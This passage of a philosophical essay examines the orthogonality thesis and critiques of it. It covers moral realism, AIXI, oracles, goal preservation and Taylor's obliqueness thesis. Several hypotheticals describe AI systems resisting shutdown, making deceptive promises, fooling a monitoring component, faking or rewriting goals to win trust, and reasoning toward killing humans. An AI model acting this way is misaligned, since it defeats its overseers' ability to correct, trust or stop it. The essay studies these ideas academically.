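Bostrom thinks the example does not undermine the orthogonality thesis, because the man could be intelligent even if his indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. He could, for instance, skilfully plan a year of dental treatment so that all the pain fell on Tuesdays.

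The philosopher Sharon Street, who has defended the man's preference, points out that, as Parfit describes him, his earlier and later selves work against each other. On Sunday he books the operation, and on Tuesday he tries to cancel it. He would have some reason to make his preferences consistent just to end this conflict. A machine that always wants paperclips has no such conflict, so the example may make goals look easier to change by reasoning than they are.

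Street also considers a man who stays indifferent to pain during the Tuesday itself. She finds him less obviously irrational, because someone who feels pain as calmly as a monk on hot coals may not really be suffering. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this changes the example. If pain bothers the man less on Tuesdays, he may simply be trying to avoid suffering, like anyone else.

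Chappell therefore offers him a choice. He can suffer intensely on a Tuesday that he believes is a Wednesday, so that his Tuesday calm can't help him, or suffer moderately on a real Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering and not about the day. If he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as before.

Although Chappell is a moral realist and believes that a final preference can be irrational, he disagrees with the post about superintelligent machines.

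### Good reasoning from a bad start

In a comment under the post, Chappell distinguishes procedural from substantive rationality, which he says roughly correspond to intelligence and wisdom. Procedural rationality means following good methods, such as weighing the evidence and avoiding contradictions, that we can describe without saying what is worth wanting. Substantive rationality means responding correctly to the reasons there really are. The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays might make no procedural error and still be, in Chappell's words, "objectively crazy".

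Chappell pictures the possible systems of belief as a giant spider web with many centres. Each centre is a cluster of beliefs that fit together as well as beliefs can. Someone who reasons well moves along a strand towards one of these clusters as their beliefs become more coherent. But nothing marks out the true cluster, so a mind that starts in the wrong part of the web may reason perfectly and end up with beliefs that are completely coherent but false.

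The post replies that reasoning can also give us new truths, not just tidy up the beliefs we already have. A machine able to take over the world would surely understand calculus and know that there can't be a married bachelor. We don't discover these truths by looking at physical objects, so the post sees no reason why the machine couldn't grasp moral truths too. Chappell answers that false views about what is possible may ultimately contradict themselves, whereas false moral views don't seem to.

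The comparison with creationism has a similar weakness. A machine that rejected evolution would make bad predictions about fossils and drug resistance in bacteria, and these would sometimes hinder it whatever its goals were. Checking its beliefs against the world would therefore tend to correct the error. The same process would not correct a machine that overrated paperclips, because overrating them need not lead to any bad predictions.

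Chappell (2012) develops the point in *Knowing What Matters* with aliens who find it obvious that pain is good and think we are bizarre for denying it. He thinks they are wrong but not necessarily inconsistent. He also holds that moral facts cause nothing. Tripping over a rock could show the aliens that they were wrong about its position, but the badness of pain can't cause anything that would show them their mistake. He says people can have moral knowledge if their minds are disposed to respond to the right things, but that an intelligent creature isn't guaranteed such a mind, and that we were lucky to get one.

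Parfit allowed that people could reason in procedurally ideal conditions and still have radically different moral beliefs, but he argued that actual people would not disagree so deeply in those conditions. This claim is about humans, so it gives no reassurance about a machine with a very different starting point.

Chappell points out that the same problem arises for learning from experience. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has. Someone could consistently treat its past risings as evidence that it won't rise tomorrow, and we couldn't refute him without relying on our own way of learning. Chappell uses the comparison to defend moral knowledge, since few people stop expecting the sun to rise because of this problem. For the orthogonality thesis, the difference between the cases matters more. A machine that learned backwards from experience would be hopeless at making paperclips,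 so it wouldn't be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. But a machine could be wrong about whether pain is bad and still be just as good at making paperclips.

None of this proves that reasoning can't reveal moral truths, and the post's account of reasoning could be correct. But the disagreement with Chappell is between two moral realists, so proving moral realism would not settle it.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

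Suppose the machine discovers the moral facts. If Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate without a desire, the discovery need not change what the machine does. According to the post, the Tuesday case refutes Hume, because a rational man would lose his indifference to pain on Tuesdays just by seeing that it was arbitrary. A follower of Hume could reply that seeing this would change the man only if he already wanted to treat similar pains alike.

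The author also answers Bostrom's suggestion that a mind could have desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, arguing that engineers train AI systems and can't simply write desires into them. If they could, giving a machine good goals would be much easier. This affects how likely engineers are to produce a particular overriding desire on purpose, but it doesn't show that a strong desire couldn't arise without anyone designing it, as our own desire for sugar did.

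The author adds that a mind bent on making paperclips would change once it experienced pleasure, because it would see that pleasure was more worth having. This assumes that the machine can feel pleasure. It also assumes that the machine would start wanting pleasure for others, since a machine that wanted only its own pleasure could still be very dangerous.

Even internalism gives critics of the orthogonality thesis less support than it seems to. Dung describes an amoralist, someone who understands morality very well in theory but has no inclination to act on it. He might be a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives his friends good moral advice. A strong internalist would say that the professor never sincerely judges that he ought to do anything, and only uses the word "ought" as other people use it. But this is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, and the professor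 can exist whatever we call his opinions. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, a strong internalist would conclude that it had not been sincere, which Dung says "is not comforting."

Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh this motivation. A machine might not be psychologically normal, and it might have other motives.

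A critic can still insist that the professor has not fully understood morality, and that a superintelligence would understand everything. This defends the third premise by making caring part of understanding, but it makes the second premise harder to defend, because the critic now needs a reason to think that intelligence brings this fuller kind of understanding. Bostrom has already allowed that a mind might plan very well without the faculty that such understanding requires.

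### Clever psychopaths

Intelligent psychopaths look like real amoralists, and the surveys in the previous section found that psychopathy has little relation to intelligence. The post gives several replies to the objection that intelligence therefore doesn't make anyone moral. One is that even psychopaths care about their own suffering. Perhaps reason requires at least that much of everybody, and a machine that cared about its own happiness might be less disastrous than one that cared only about paperclips. But natural selection is enough to explain why psychopaths mind pain. An ancestor indifferent to injury would probably have left few descendants, however well he reasoned.

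Another answer is that moving from caring about oneself to caring about everyone requires a difficult argument of Parfit's, and that most people are too weak-willed to do what they have most reason to do. Clever people also disagree about the nature of consciousness, but we don't conclude that perfect reasoning could never settle the question. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one clever psychopath refutes the argument, but it also means that one clever, kind person doesn't support it.

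Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, draws a different lesson from psychopaths. He cites evidence that they have cognitive deficits, and suggests that people learn to respond to moral considerations and to other features of the world together, and that each ability depends on the other. If so, removing a machine's sensitivity to morality might damage its ability to solve problems. Dung replies that Railton's argument concerns the ability to recognise what is right. A machine could need to recognise what is right in order to predict people, as a confidence trickster does, without wanting to do it.

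### One word, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for worrying about superintelligent AI uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the case as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
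3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think the first premise is about general intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it. A machine that could only play chess would not escape anyone's control. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a goal that somebody has supplied. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so we should expect a machine with greater general intelligence to be able to as well. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow from them.

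Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that threatened humanity would have to think like the general. But the general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war. Considering her options more widely doesn't make her want the other side to win, so the example doesn't show that broad thinking changes final goals.

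Their other example is a superintelligent machine that wants to win at the board game Go. In the stories people tell about AI risk, it can realise that it could bribe its opponent, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But it apparently can't realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon ask why a mind that can have the first thoughts couldn't have the second.

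Häggström replies that the machine can have all of these thoughts. But it can consider a thought without concluding that it is true, and greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach. A very intelligent machine will not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the machine will see that keeping a promise is not better when it makes no difference to the game. If it means "causes less suffering", the machine may well agree that keeping promises is better, but carry on as before because it cares about Go.

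Häggström says that if a machine that wants paperclips asks whether it should care about ecosystems instead, it can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips, so it will usually keep the goal it has. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips and must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal.

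Häggström later admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which the three premises about moral facts would rule out. But his reply to the charge of ambiguity does not depend on that answer. A machine needs broad understanding to be dangerous, including an understanding of people and their morals, and it can use all of this to pursue one goal. Müller and Cannon anticipate this kind of defence and ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation. Dung's example of the professor is a reason to think that it is, at least for the kind of insight a dangerous machine would need.

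People do revise their goals, though, and someone who thinks machines would not should be able to explain the difference. Häggström, like Bostrom, thinks people are unsure what their final goals are, and adds that they try out different ones until something suits them. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which they never revise. A hunger striker, for example, still feels hungry while refusing food. Both explanations are plausible, but Häggström's is rather convenient for his side. A critic could say that the same people are gradually discovering what is worth wanting.

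According to the post, someone who was 99 per cent sure that AI would kill everyone should be only about 50 per cent sure after finding the argument from moral realism plausible. This assumes that a machine that discovered the true morality would let us live. Häggström cites Bostrom's example in which the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on it might turn everything, including us, into whatever material feels the most pleasure per kilogram. The post's author accepts that the machine should kill us if that really were for the best, but most people who hope that a superintelligence will be moral are probably hoping for a different outcome.

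### Where human moral change comes from

People's use of contraception does not show that reasoning alone can give them new final goals. A couple who put off having children may only be trading one evolved desire against others, such as the desires for status and comfort. A priest who gives up sex and family may be acting on a love of God that he learned from his culture and a wish for his community's respect.

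Moral arguments often work in a similar way. Someone who argues against slavery might ask a slave owner to imagine his own children in chains. This could change what the owner supports, and perhaps what he cares about, but only because he already loves his children and can see that the difference between them and the people he owns is arbitrary. The same demand for consistency would not make a paperclip maximiser care about people. It might only make the machine more impartial about paperclips, by persuading it that one in a distant galaxy is worth as much as one nearby.

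Better behaviour can also occur without new final goals. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) describe three ways intelligence might lead to kindness. A mind might find that kindness serves its existing goals, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They think each is insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless people deliberately design for it. Only the third clearly involves acquiring a new final goal.

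The best historical evidence for the critics may be that so many societies have moved towards liberal values. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that they did so because people came to recognise that these values are objectively correct. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, explains the convergence without appealing to moral discovery. Many people benefit from liberal values and so have a selfish reason to support them. As societies grow richer, they also become better at suppressing violence, and people who feel safe find it easier to sympathise with others. Cofnas concludes that the convergence by itself supports neither moral realism nor its rejection.

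The principle of universal benevolence is a harder case for Cofnas. It holds that we have a reason to do as much good as possible for all sentient beings, impartially. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that natural selection can't explain why anyone believes this, since it seems to favour caring about relatives and allies. They agree that evolution undermines most of our ordinary moral beliefs, but think this one survives. Cofnas replies with a possible natural explanation and argues that if one is available, we don't need moral facts to explain the belief. He admits that all such explanations, including his own, are speculative. A principle that a few philosophers reached by argument is still better evidence of what reasoning can do than a change in public opinion, because fewer people had anything to gain from it. But those philosophers were human, and presumably cared about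 some other people's suffering before they began reasoning.

### Telling the explanations apart

History could provide some evidence about whether Huemer or Cofnas is right. If people became more liberal because they were safer and richer, liberal values should retreat when a country becomes poorer and more violent. If people discovered moral truths, they should mostly keep believing them even then, as mathematicians keep believing theorems during a recession. Researchers would need to ask people what they believe as well as watch what they do, since a frightened person may do something he still thinks is wrong. It would also help to know who changed their minds first. Slave owners who turned against slavery even though they lost a great deal by it would be better evidence of moral insight than opponents of slavery who competed with slaves for work.

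Even moral insight might depend on the values people already have. To find out whether reasoning alone can change final goals, we would need to compare minds that start with different ones. Suppose we could measure, from 0 to 10, how much someone cares about strangers for their own sake. An ordinary person starts at 4 and an intelligent psychopath starts at 0, and both spend years studying and reasoning about ethics. If reasoning alone supplies the goal, both might end up at 9. If reasoning only develops what a person already cares about, the ordinary person might still reach 9, but the psychopath would stay at 0.

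Observing only the ordinary person could not separate the two explanations, because both predict that she will rise from 4 to 9. We would have to see whether the psychopath made sacrifices for strangers when he thought nobody would find out, since he could learn to give the right answers in a seminar. If he did make them, and we could rule out sympathy he had from the start, that would be evidence that reasoning can create concern for others. If he didn't, a critic could still say that he had not reasoned well enough.

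Häggström describes a more general version of this comparison, which Armstrong suggested to him. A mind's final goal is pictured as a point that may move as the mind reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point can come to rest almost anywhere. If there is one true morality that every intelligent mind must follow, there is only one resting place. There could also be a number in between, in which case the goal a mind ended up with would depend on where it began. People all begin in roughly the same region, so even if everyone eventually agreed about what to want, we would not know whether a mind that began elsewhere would agree.

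## Whether a mind can be built around any goal

Supporters of the orthogonality thesis also argue for it without relying on evidence from humans. They describe a mind in enough detail to see which part holds the goal, then ask whether changing the goal would stop any other part from working.

### A planner with a replaceable goal

Suppose a program has to choose an action. It predicts how likely each outcome would be after each action, and a utility function *U* gives every outcome a number. The program then picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

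EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*)

where the sum is over all outcomes *o*. The probabilities are the program's beliefs about the world, and *U* is its goal.

Say the program controls a steel factory for a month and has three options. It can make 1,000 paperclips with certainty. It can make syringes for a clinic, with a 90 per cent chance that they arrive in time to treat 500 people. Or it can refit the factory to make both. The refit has a 60 per cent chance of working, in which case the factory will produce 1,500 paperclips and enough syringes for 600 people. If the refit fails, the factory will produce nothing.

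| Action | *U* = paperclips | *U* = patients | *U* = paperclips + 2 × patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Make syringes | 0 | 450 | 900 |
| Refit the factory | 900 | 360 | 1,620 |

The program makes paperclips if *U* assigns value only to paperclips, makes syringes if *U* assigns value only to patients, and refits the factory if *U* assigns one patient the same value as two paperclips. It uses the same predictions and method each time, and changing *U* makes the predictions no better or worse.

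As Armstrong says, the thesis is trivially true of any AI with a separate utility function, because a programmer can replace that function with another. But many minds don't have one. An economist might describe a shopper's choices with a utility function, but nobody could find it in the shopper's head and swap it. The same is true of neural networks. Armstrong therefore uses a looser test, and counts something as having a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, if a machine ends up making ice cream wherever we put it, making ice cream is one of its goals.

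The factory example also leaves out the hardest part of planning because it supplies the probabilities. A real planner would have to work them out, and most of its intelligence would go into doing so. A critic could say that a mind learns to predict the world well only if it cares about the right things.

### AIXI, the ideal case

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. It learns its predictions from scratch. It starts with every hypothesis that a computer program could express about how the world works and what earns a reward, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis roughly halves its starting probability. AIXI updates these probabilities as it observes the world, and chooses its actions to maximise expected total reward.

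*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may get more reward in a particular environment. Armstrong uses AIXI to argue that learning well does not require a particular goal. Any measurable goal can serve as a reward signal, and AIXI's method is the same whatever the reward is for.

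However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI can behave disastrously if that language is badly chosen. If we measure intelligence using a different language's weights, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable way of behaving can score close to the maximum. This is a serious objection to Armstrong's claim that AIXI is the best possible agent. It is a weaker objection to the orthogonality thesis, because the problem comes from AIXI's initial beliefs, not from what its rewards are for.

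The original AIXI agent maximizes only rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists. The extended agent still learns by taking actions and receiving perceptions from its environment. If its utility function depends only on those actions and perceptions, an agent designed to seek diamonds might accept anything its sensors couldn't distinguish from diamonds.

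Another difficulty affects agents with unbounded utility functions, which set no limit on how good an outcome can be. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that if such an agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment, the expected utility of any policy is undefined. The proof relies on some assumptions, one of which de Blanc admits may not be plausible.

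Expected utility can fail as a guide to action. Suppose an action has a 1/2 chance of producing 2 paperclips, a 1/4 chance of producing 4, a 1/8 chance of producing 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of paperclips, so the total grows without limit. If every action has possibilities like these, an agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips can't tell which action is best.

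This rules out a class of goals for a class of agents, but those agents could still maximise paperclips. An agent could give *n* paperclips a utility of *n*/(*n* + 1,000,000), which rises with *n* but never reaches 1. It would still always prefer more paperclips to fewer.

### From ideal agents to real ones

No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations. To get from AIXI to something that could exist, Armstrong imagines an agent with unlimited resources and a goal *G* designing a machine to achieve *G* in our world. The agent would design the best such machine that physics allows, and that machine could exist even though the agent could not. But the best possible machine for *G* might not be very good. A critic who thinks that real-world intelligence is incompatible with some goals would expect every possible machine for those goals to be mediocre at best.

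Yudkowsky replies to this critic that researchers have written down designs for agents that can reason about themselves and rewrite themselves, all of which leave the choice of utility function open. These designs are far too slow to be practical. As of early 2017, the computing time of the most recent ones grew roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the statements the agent considers. Raising *n* from 5 to 6 would increase this number from about 4 billion to about 18 billion billion.

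According to Yudkowsky, anyone who thinks all AIs will end up valuing sapient life has to claim that efficient versions of these designs can exist for agents that protect sapient life but not for agents that make paperclips, which would be a strange coincidence. However, he does not describe an efficient version for either goal, so this is mainly an argument about which side has more to prove.

### Hiring a mind and asking an oracle

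In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, aliens pay for paperclips. An ordinary worker would make the same predictions and search for a good plan in the same way whatever her reason for wanting paperclips. If we could connect the result of her search directly to her actions, without payment, we would have an agent that makes paperclips because it wants them.

A hired person also has other motives, though, such as curiosity, which might lead them to discover electromagnetism. One might expect an agent that cares only about paperclips to ignore it and eventually fall behind. Yudkowsky answers that if we can see that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, an agent that predicts at least as well as we do can see it too, and will study it for that reason.

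This assumes that an agent can act on the best plan it finds. A drug addict may know that he would get more drugs over his lifetime if he trained for a well-paid job first, and still be unable to wait. Predicting better would not solve his problem, which is in how his wants control his actions. But the addict shows only that some minds work this way, and the no-extra-difficulty claim does not require every mind that wants paperclips to be patient.

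Armstrong observes that people will do almost anything with a gun to their head, and that some will organise the logistics of a genocide for a salary. He suggests building a single machine that contains both the worker and the employer. One part would be an intelligent agent that cares only about surviving. The other would measure progress towards *G* and punish or erase the agent if it made too little. The second part could be quite stupid, because it would only have to measure.

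The weakness of this design is that the intelligent part would have a strong incentive to fool the measuring part, and would get better at doing so as it became more intelligent. Armstrong thinks that a humanlike agent would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors. Even if he is right, we could not rely on a mind unlike ours to do the same.

His oracle argument is more direct. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that answers questions about the world accurately. If we had one, we could connect it to an AI of roughly human intelligence that wanted *G*. The weaker AI would ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served *G*, so the pair would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks no superintelligence could want *G* must therefore think nobody could build an oracle. They must also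 think a mind that can predict the effects of its actions would lose this general skill if its goal changed.

How capable the pair would be depends on what the oracle can answer. If it can only predict the results of plans that the smaller AI proposes, the smaller AI may never propose the best one, since a plan with 20 yes-or-no decisions has more than a million versions. The pair would do much better if the oracle could identify the plan that would produce the most paperclips, but then the oracle would be doing the planning.

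A critic might also say that an oracle could learn about the world only by having goals of its own, and would mislead anyone who wanted its answers for a bad purpose. This position is consistent, but it implies that a system clever enough to answer hard questions would have to care what people did with the answers. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. There is no sign of this concern in today's calculators and weather models, although they are far from superintelligent.

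### Gandhi's pill

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment about Gandhi to answer the worry that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might stop wanting paperclips once it could rewrite itself. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows this and refuses, because he expects that taking the pill would lead to more murders, and he judges that outcome by his current values.

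The planner would reason in the same way, because rewriting *U* is another action it evaluates with its present *U*. Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for keeping one's final goals intact. He thinks it may be even more basic than survival for a software agent, because such an agent can copy itself or switch bodies and only needs to ensure that something keeps pursuing the goal.

The argument gives such an agent a reason to protect its goal, but the agent could still lose it by accident. The agent also cannot resist a change it does not foresee. Gandhi might take the pill if he thought it was an aspirin. People sometimes accept even changes they foresee. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake, but who does not yet care much about it or even like children. He suggests that this person may already have a final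 goal of becoming someone who cares about another person in this way, or of having the experiences and social role of a parent.

Armstrong points out that designers would resist such changes too. If all superintelligences converged on one morality, a designer who wanted something else could not build a machine that shared her goal, even if she knew about the convergence and did everything she could to prevent it. He also asks why failed attempts should all lead to the same goal. If designers can't give machines the goals they intend, accidents and mistakes might produce a wider range of goals.

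Yudkowsky reports a less comforting possibility, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano takes seriously but does not mainly expect. Perhaps only some goals can survive in a powerful AI that keeps modifying itself, and kindness to people is not one of them. For example, an AI might be able to retrain itself reliably only towards goals about its own sense data, because it can check those directly. The no-extra-cost claim would then be false, but in a way that makes a good machine harder to build.

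### Goals that do not fit

Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. Bostrom treats one of these, the wish to be stupid, as an exception to the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how an agent with that wish could have become clever. Wanting to impress people who prefer inefficient agents would raise the same problem.

A stranger example relies on Gödel's theorem, which implies that a consistent reasoner of a certain kind can't prove at least one true statement about itself. An agent could want to prove the statement that a more intelligent version of itself couldn't prove. If it became that version, it could no longer achieve its goal.

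Goals such as being stupid refute the literal claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, which is why Armstrong and Bostrom do not make it. Such goals do little to weaken the claim that pursuing a goal for its own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. An agent paid to make itself stupid would find it just as hard to stay clever as one that wanted to be stupid for its own sake.

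The orthogonality thesis also covers impossible goals. Armstrong says an intelligent agent could want to disprove a basic rule of classical logic. It would soon realise that this means showing classical logic to be inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

Some goals are too complex to store. An agent with room for 10¹² bits can hold only a thousandth of a goal that takes 10¹⁵ bits to write down. Other goals are too slow to check. An agent with such a goal might do better by watching some quick indicator of success, but then it would behave, most of the time, as if it wanted the indicator.

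Some goals are too complex for some minds to have, mostly minds of low intelligence. This counts against the possibility claim, if we read it without its exceptions, and against statistical independence between goals and intelligence. But it doesn't show that having a complex goal is harder than pursuing it for someone else, because a hired agent would also have to know what to produce.

Setting aside awkward goals makes the thesis more plausible but may also make it less useful. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Geraschenko (2016) asks about a powerful agent with circular preferences. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. No utility function fits these preferences, because *U*(apples) would have to be greater than itself. A trader could also sell the agent three swaps for a penny each, leaving it with the fruit it started with and three pennies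 less.

Supporters of the thesis told Geraschenko that circular preferences do not count as goals. He replies that a deeper understanding of intelligence might rule out many other goals too. He thinks the thesis is probably false if "goals" means everything we can't yet rule out, and true by definition if it means whatever goals powerful agents can have. He also thinks the sheer number of possible minds proves little, since there are infinitely many integers but none has two different prime factorisations.

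Yudkowsky accepts that the size of the space does not settle the question. But he says the arguments he relies on still work if we consider only agents without circular preferences, since these should still include both a paperclip maximiser and a friendly AI. This answers the charge that the thesis is empty. Paperclips and human welfare are goals we can name in advance, so the claim that a superintelligence could have either is not true by definition.

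Circular preferences may not seriously harm an agent. Bostrom discusses a similar case, in which an agent's beliefs break the rules of probability and a bookmaker could exploit them to take its money. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are, and may save the effort of correcting them.

### Agents that change their own goals

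Bostrom lists four reasons why an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might want to make a good impression on others who can see its goals. It might want to satisfy or frustrate others' wishes about what its goals should be. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or part of its goal might take up a lot of memory and be so unlikely to matter that the agent is better off deleting it.

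Miller and colleagues, who include Häggström, imagine an AI that changes its own goals to make a good impression. It wants only paperclips at first, but when it reaches human-level intelligence it realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after their interests, but sees that it would break the promise as soon as it was safe to do so, and that the programmers know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it adds human flourishing to its goals, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check that the change is real. As a result, it no longer wants to kill everyone by the time it is able to.

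A paperclip maximiser would give up part of its goal if it expected to make more paperclips that way. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving with its original goal and would then make a million paperclips, so the expected number is 100,000. If rewriting its goal raises the chance of survival to 90 per cent but means it would then make only 400,000, the expected number is 360,000.

The change makes sense only if the agent expects to do better by its old goal, cares how others treat it, and has a goal that they can at least partly see. An agent would rather fake the change if it could, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. But once agents can make such changes, refusing to make one looks suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this to a first date on which you could cast a spell that visibly forced you to tell the truth. If your date knew you could cast it, not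 casting it would make you look dishonest.

A series of reasonable goal changes can also end very badly by the standard of the original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser ally, and each adopts a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, which threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because the extra thumbtacks would outweigh the lost paperclips, and so the original paperclip maximiser ends up wanting to get rid of paperclips.

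These cases weaken the claim that intelligent agents always keep their final goals, so they limit what we can infer from Gandhi's refusal. They also refute the claim that every goal is compatible with every environment, but they don't refute the possibility claim.

Whether Yudkowsky's claim of no extra difficulty holds depends on what counts as a difficulty. The programmers would probably have been less afraid of an AI that made paperclips because they had asked it to, so wanting paperclips for their own sake did make them harder to get. But Yudkowsky's claim is about the thinking an agent has to do, and this AI's trouble was that people didn't trust it, not that it couldn't work out how to make paperclips. Häggström himself reviewed several objections to Bostrom's theory, including self-referential goals, in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, and called them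 "far from conclusive".

### The obliqueness thesis

Geraschenko also asks about an agent that wants as much phlogiston as possible. Eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off this substance, but it doesn't exist. An agent with a poor grasp of chemistry could want it. A more intelligent agent would discover the mistake and have to decide what to pursue instead, and its old goal doesn't determine what that should be. It might hoard charcoal, which chemists believed was rich in phlogiston, or remove oxygen from the air, because they thought oxygen was air without phlogiston.

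The AI researcher Jessica Taylor makes a general criticism that covers cases like this. Her obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change a mind's values but does not bring all minds to the same values. She therefore rejects both convergence and the claim that building a mind around a particular goal adds no extra difficulty. She thinks the planner with separate slots for beliefs and goals is a misleading picture of a real mind, in which the two do not separate cleanly.

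One of Taylor's arguments is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose Ann thinks that rain and sunshine are equally likely. She values taking an umbrella at 8 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home at 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The expected values are 6 and 5, so she takes it. Bob thinks that the chance of rain is 2/3, but he cares only half as much as Ann about what happens in the rain. His expected values are 4 and about 3.3, two-thirds of Ann's. He will make the same choice as Ann here and in every similar case, so we can't tell from their choices whether they differ in beliefs or in values. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes values as well.

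She considers this one of her weaker arguments. An engineer who built Ann and Bob as programs could see from the code which numbers were probabilities, even if nobody else could tell from watching Ann and Bob.

Her argument from changing concepts is harder to answer. A mind has to express its goal in terms of what it thinks exists, and a more intelligent mind usually has a better theory of what exists. Evolution gave people desires for things such as food and social acceptance long before anyone knew physics. Some people who learn physics begin to suspect that free will and morality are not real, and no longer know how their old values apply. Thinking can also reveal that two things are alike in a way that matters. Someone who believes that he would cease to exist if his atoms were replaced may change his mind when he learns that atoms of the same type are interchangeable. It is hard to say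 that he has only learned a new fact and that his values have stayed the same.

Even the concept of a paperclip may be less stable than it seems. A mouse has no such concept, and a mind far beyond ours might find the category as arbitrary as we would find "things that were once near a duck". Geraschenko wonders whether a paperclip maximiser would broaden its definition of a paperclip when it learned that static electricity can hold papers together.

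Defenders can reply that an agent can translate a goal without giving it up. Bostrom allows in a note that an agent whose theory of the world changes might restate its goal in the new terms. This works well when the old concept was roughly right. Physicists replaced their account of matter in the twentieth century, and people could still identify paperclips. A goal defined in terms of phlogiston is harder to translate, but an agent could avoid this problem by starting with accurate concepts. The possibility claim requires only that some highly intelligent mind could begin with a good theory of physics and want as many steel objects of a certain shape as possible.

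Taylor finds the existing methods for translating goals unsatisfying and doubts that a good one exists. But the failure to find one so far is only weak evidence for that. The problem also arises for agents that pursue a goal only as a means to something else. A worker paid to produce phlogiston would be just as puzzled by her contract, although she could ask her employer what he really wanted, whereas an agent with phlogiston as its final goal would have nobody to ask.

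The obliqueness thesis therefore weakens the idea that a mind's goal stays fixed as its intelligence grows more than it weakens the idea that intelligent minds could have strange goals. Taylor thinks agents like paperclip maximisers seem possible. She guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is only about 3 degrees, where 0 would be perfect convergence and 90 would be orthogonality, but a reader of her essay suspected it was closer to 60. Neither had a measurement to support their figure. Unless the angle is zero, minds that start with different goals can still end up with different goals, so it matters how people build them.

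### Goals within an architecture

Another of Taylor's arguments concerns how a mind learns. In the video game *Minecraft*, a program rewarded only for beating the game fails in practice. A program rewarded for exploring and collecting resources is much more likely to win, even though it isn't rewarded for winning. Taylor concludes that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is not an orthogonal architecture, because some reward functions produce more capable agents than others.

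The difference can be large. Suppose a program must make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and gets a reward only if all of them are right. A program that chooses at random will succeed about once in a million attempts, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. It needs roughly 727,000 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once, and it learns nothing until it succeeds, because getting 19 choices right earns no more than getting none right. If it instead gets a small reward right after each correct choice, it needs at most two tries to learn each one, or 40 tries in all. With 40 choices, the random program's chance of success falls to about one in a trillion, while the program rewarded after each correct choice needs at most 80 tries.

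The same problem helps explain why natural selection did not make fitness itself one of our goals. Suppose one of our ancestors made 20 decisions a day about food, danger and other people. By the age of 20 she would have made about 146,000 decisions, and might have had one or two children. If surviving descendants had been the only thing she found rewarding, she would have had almost no way to learn which decisions had helped. Hunger, fear and affection guided her from hour to hour instead.

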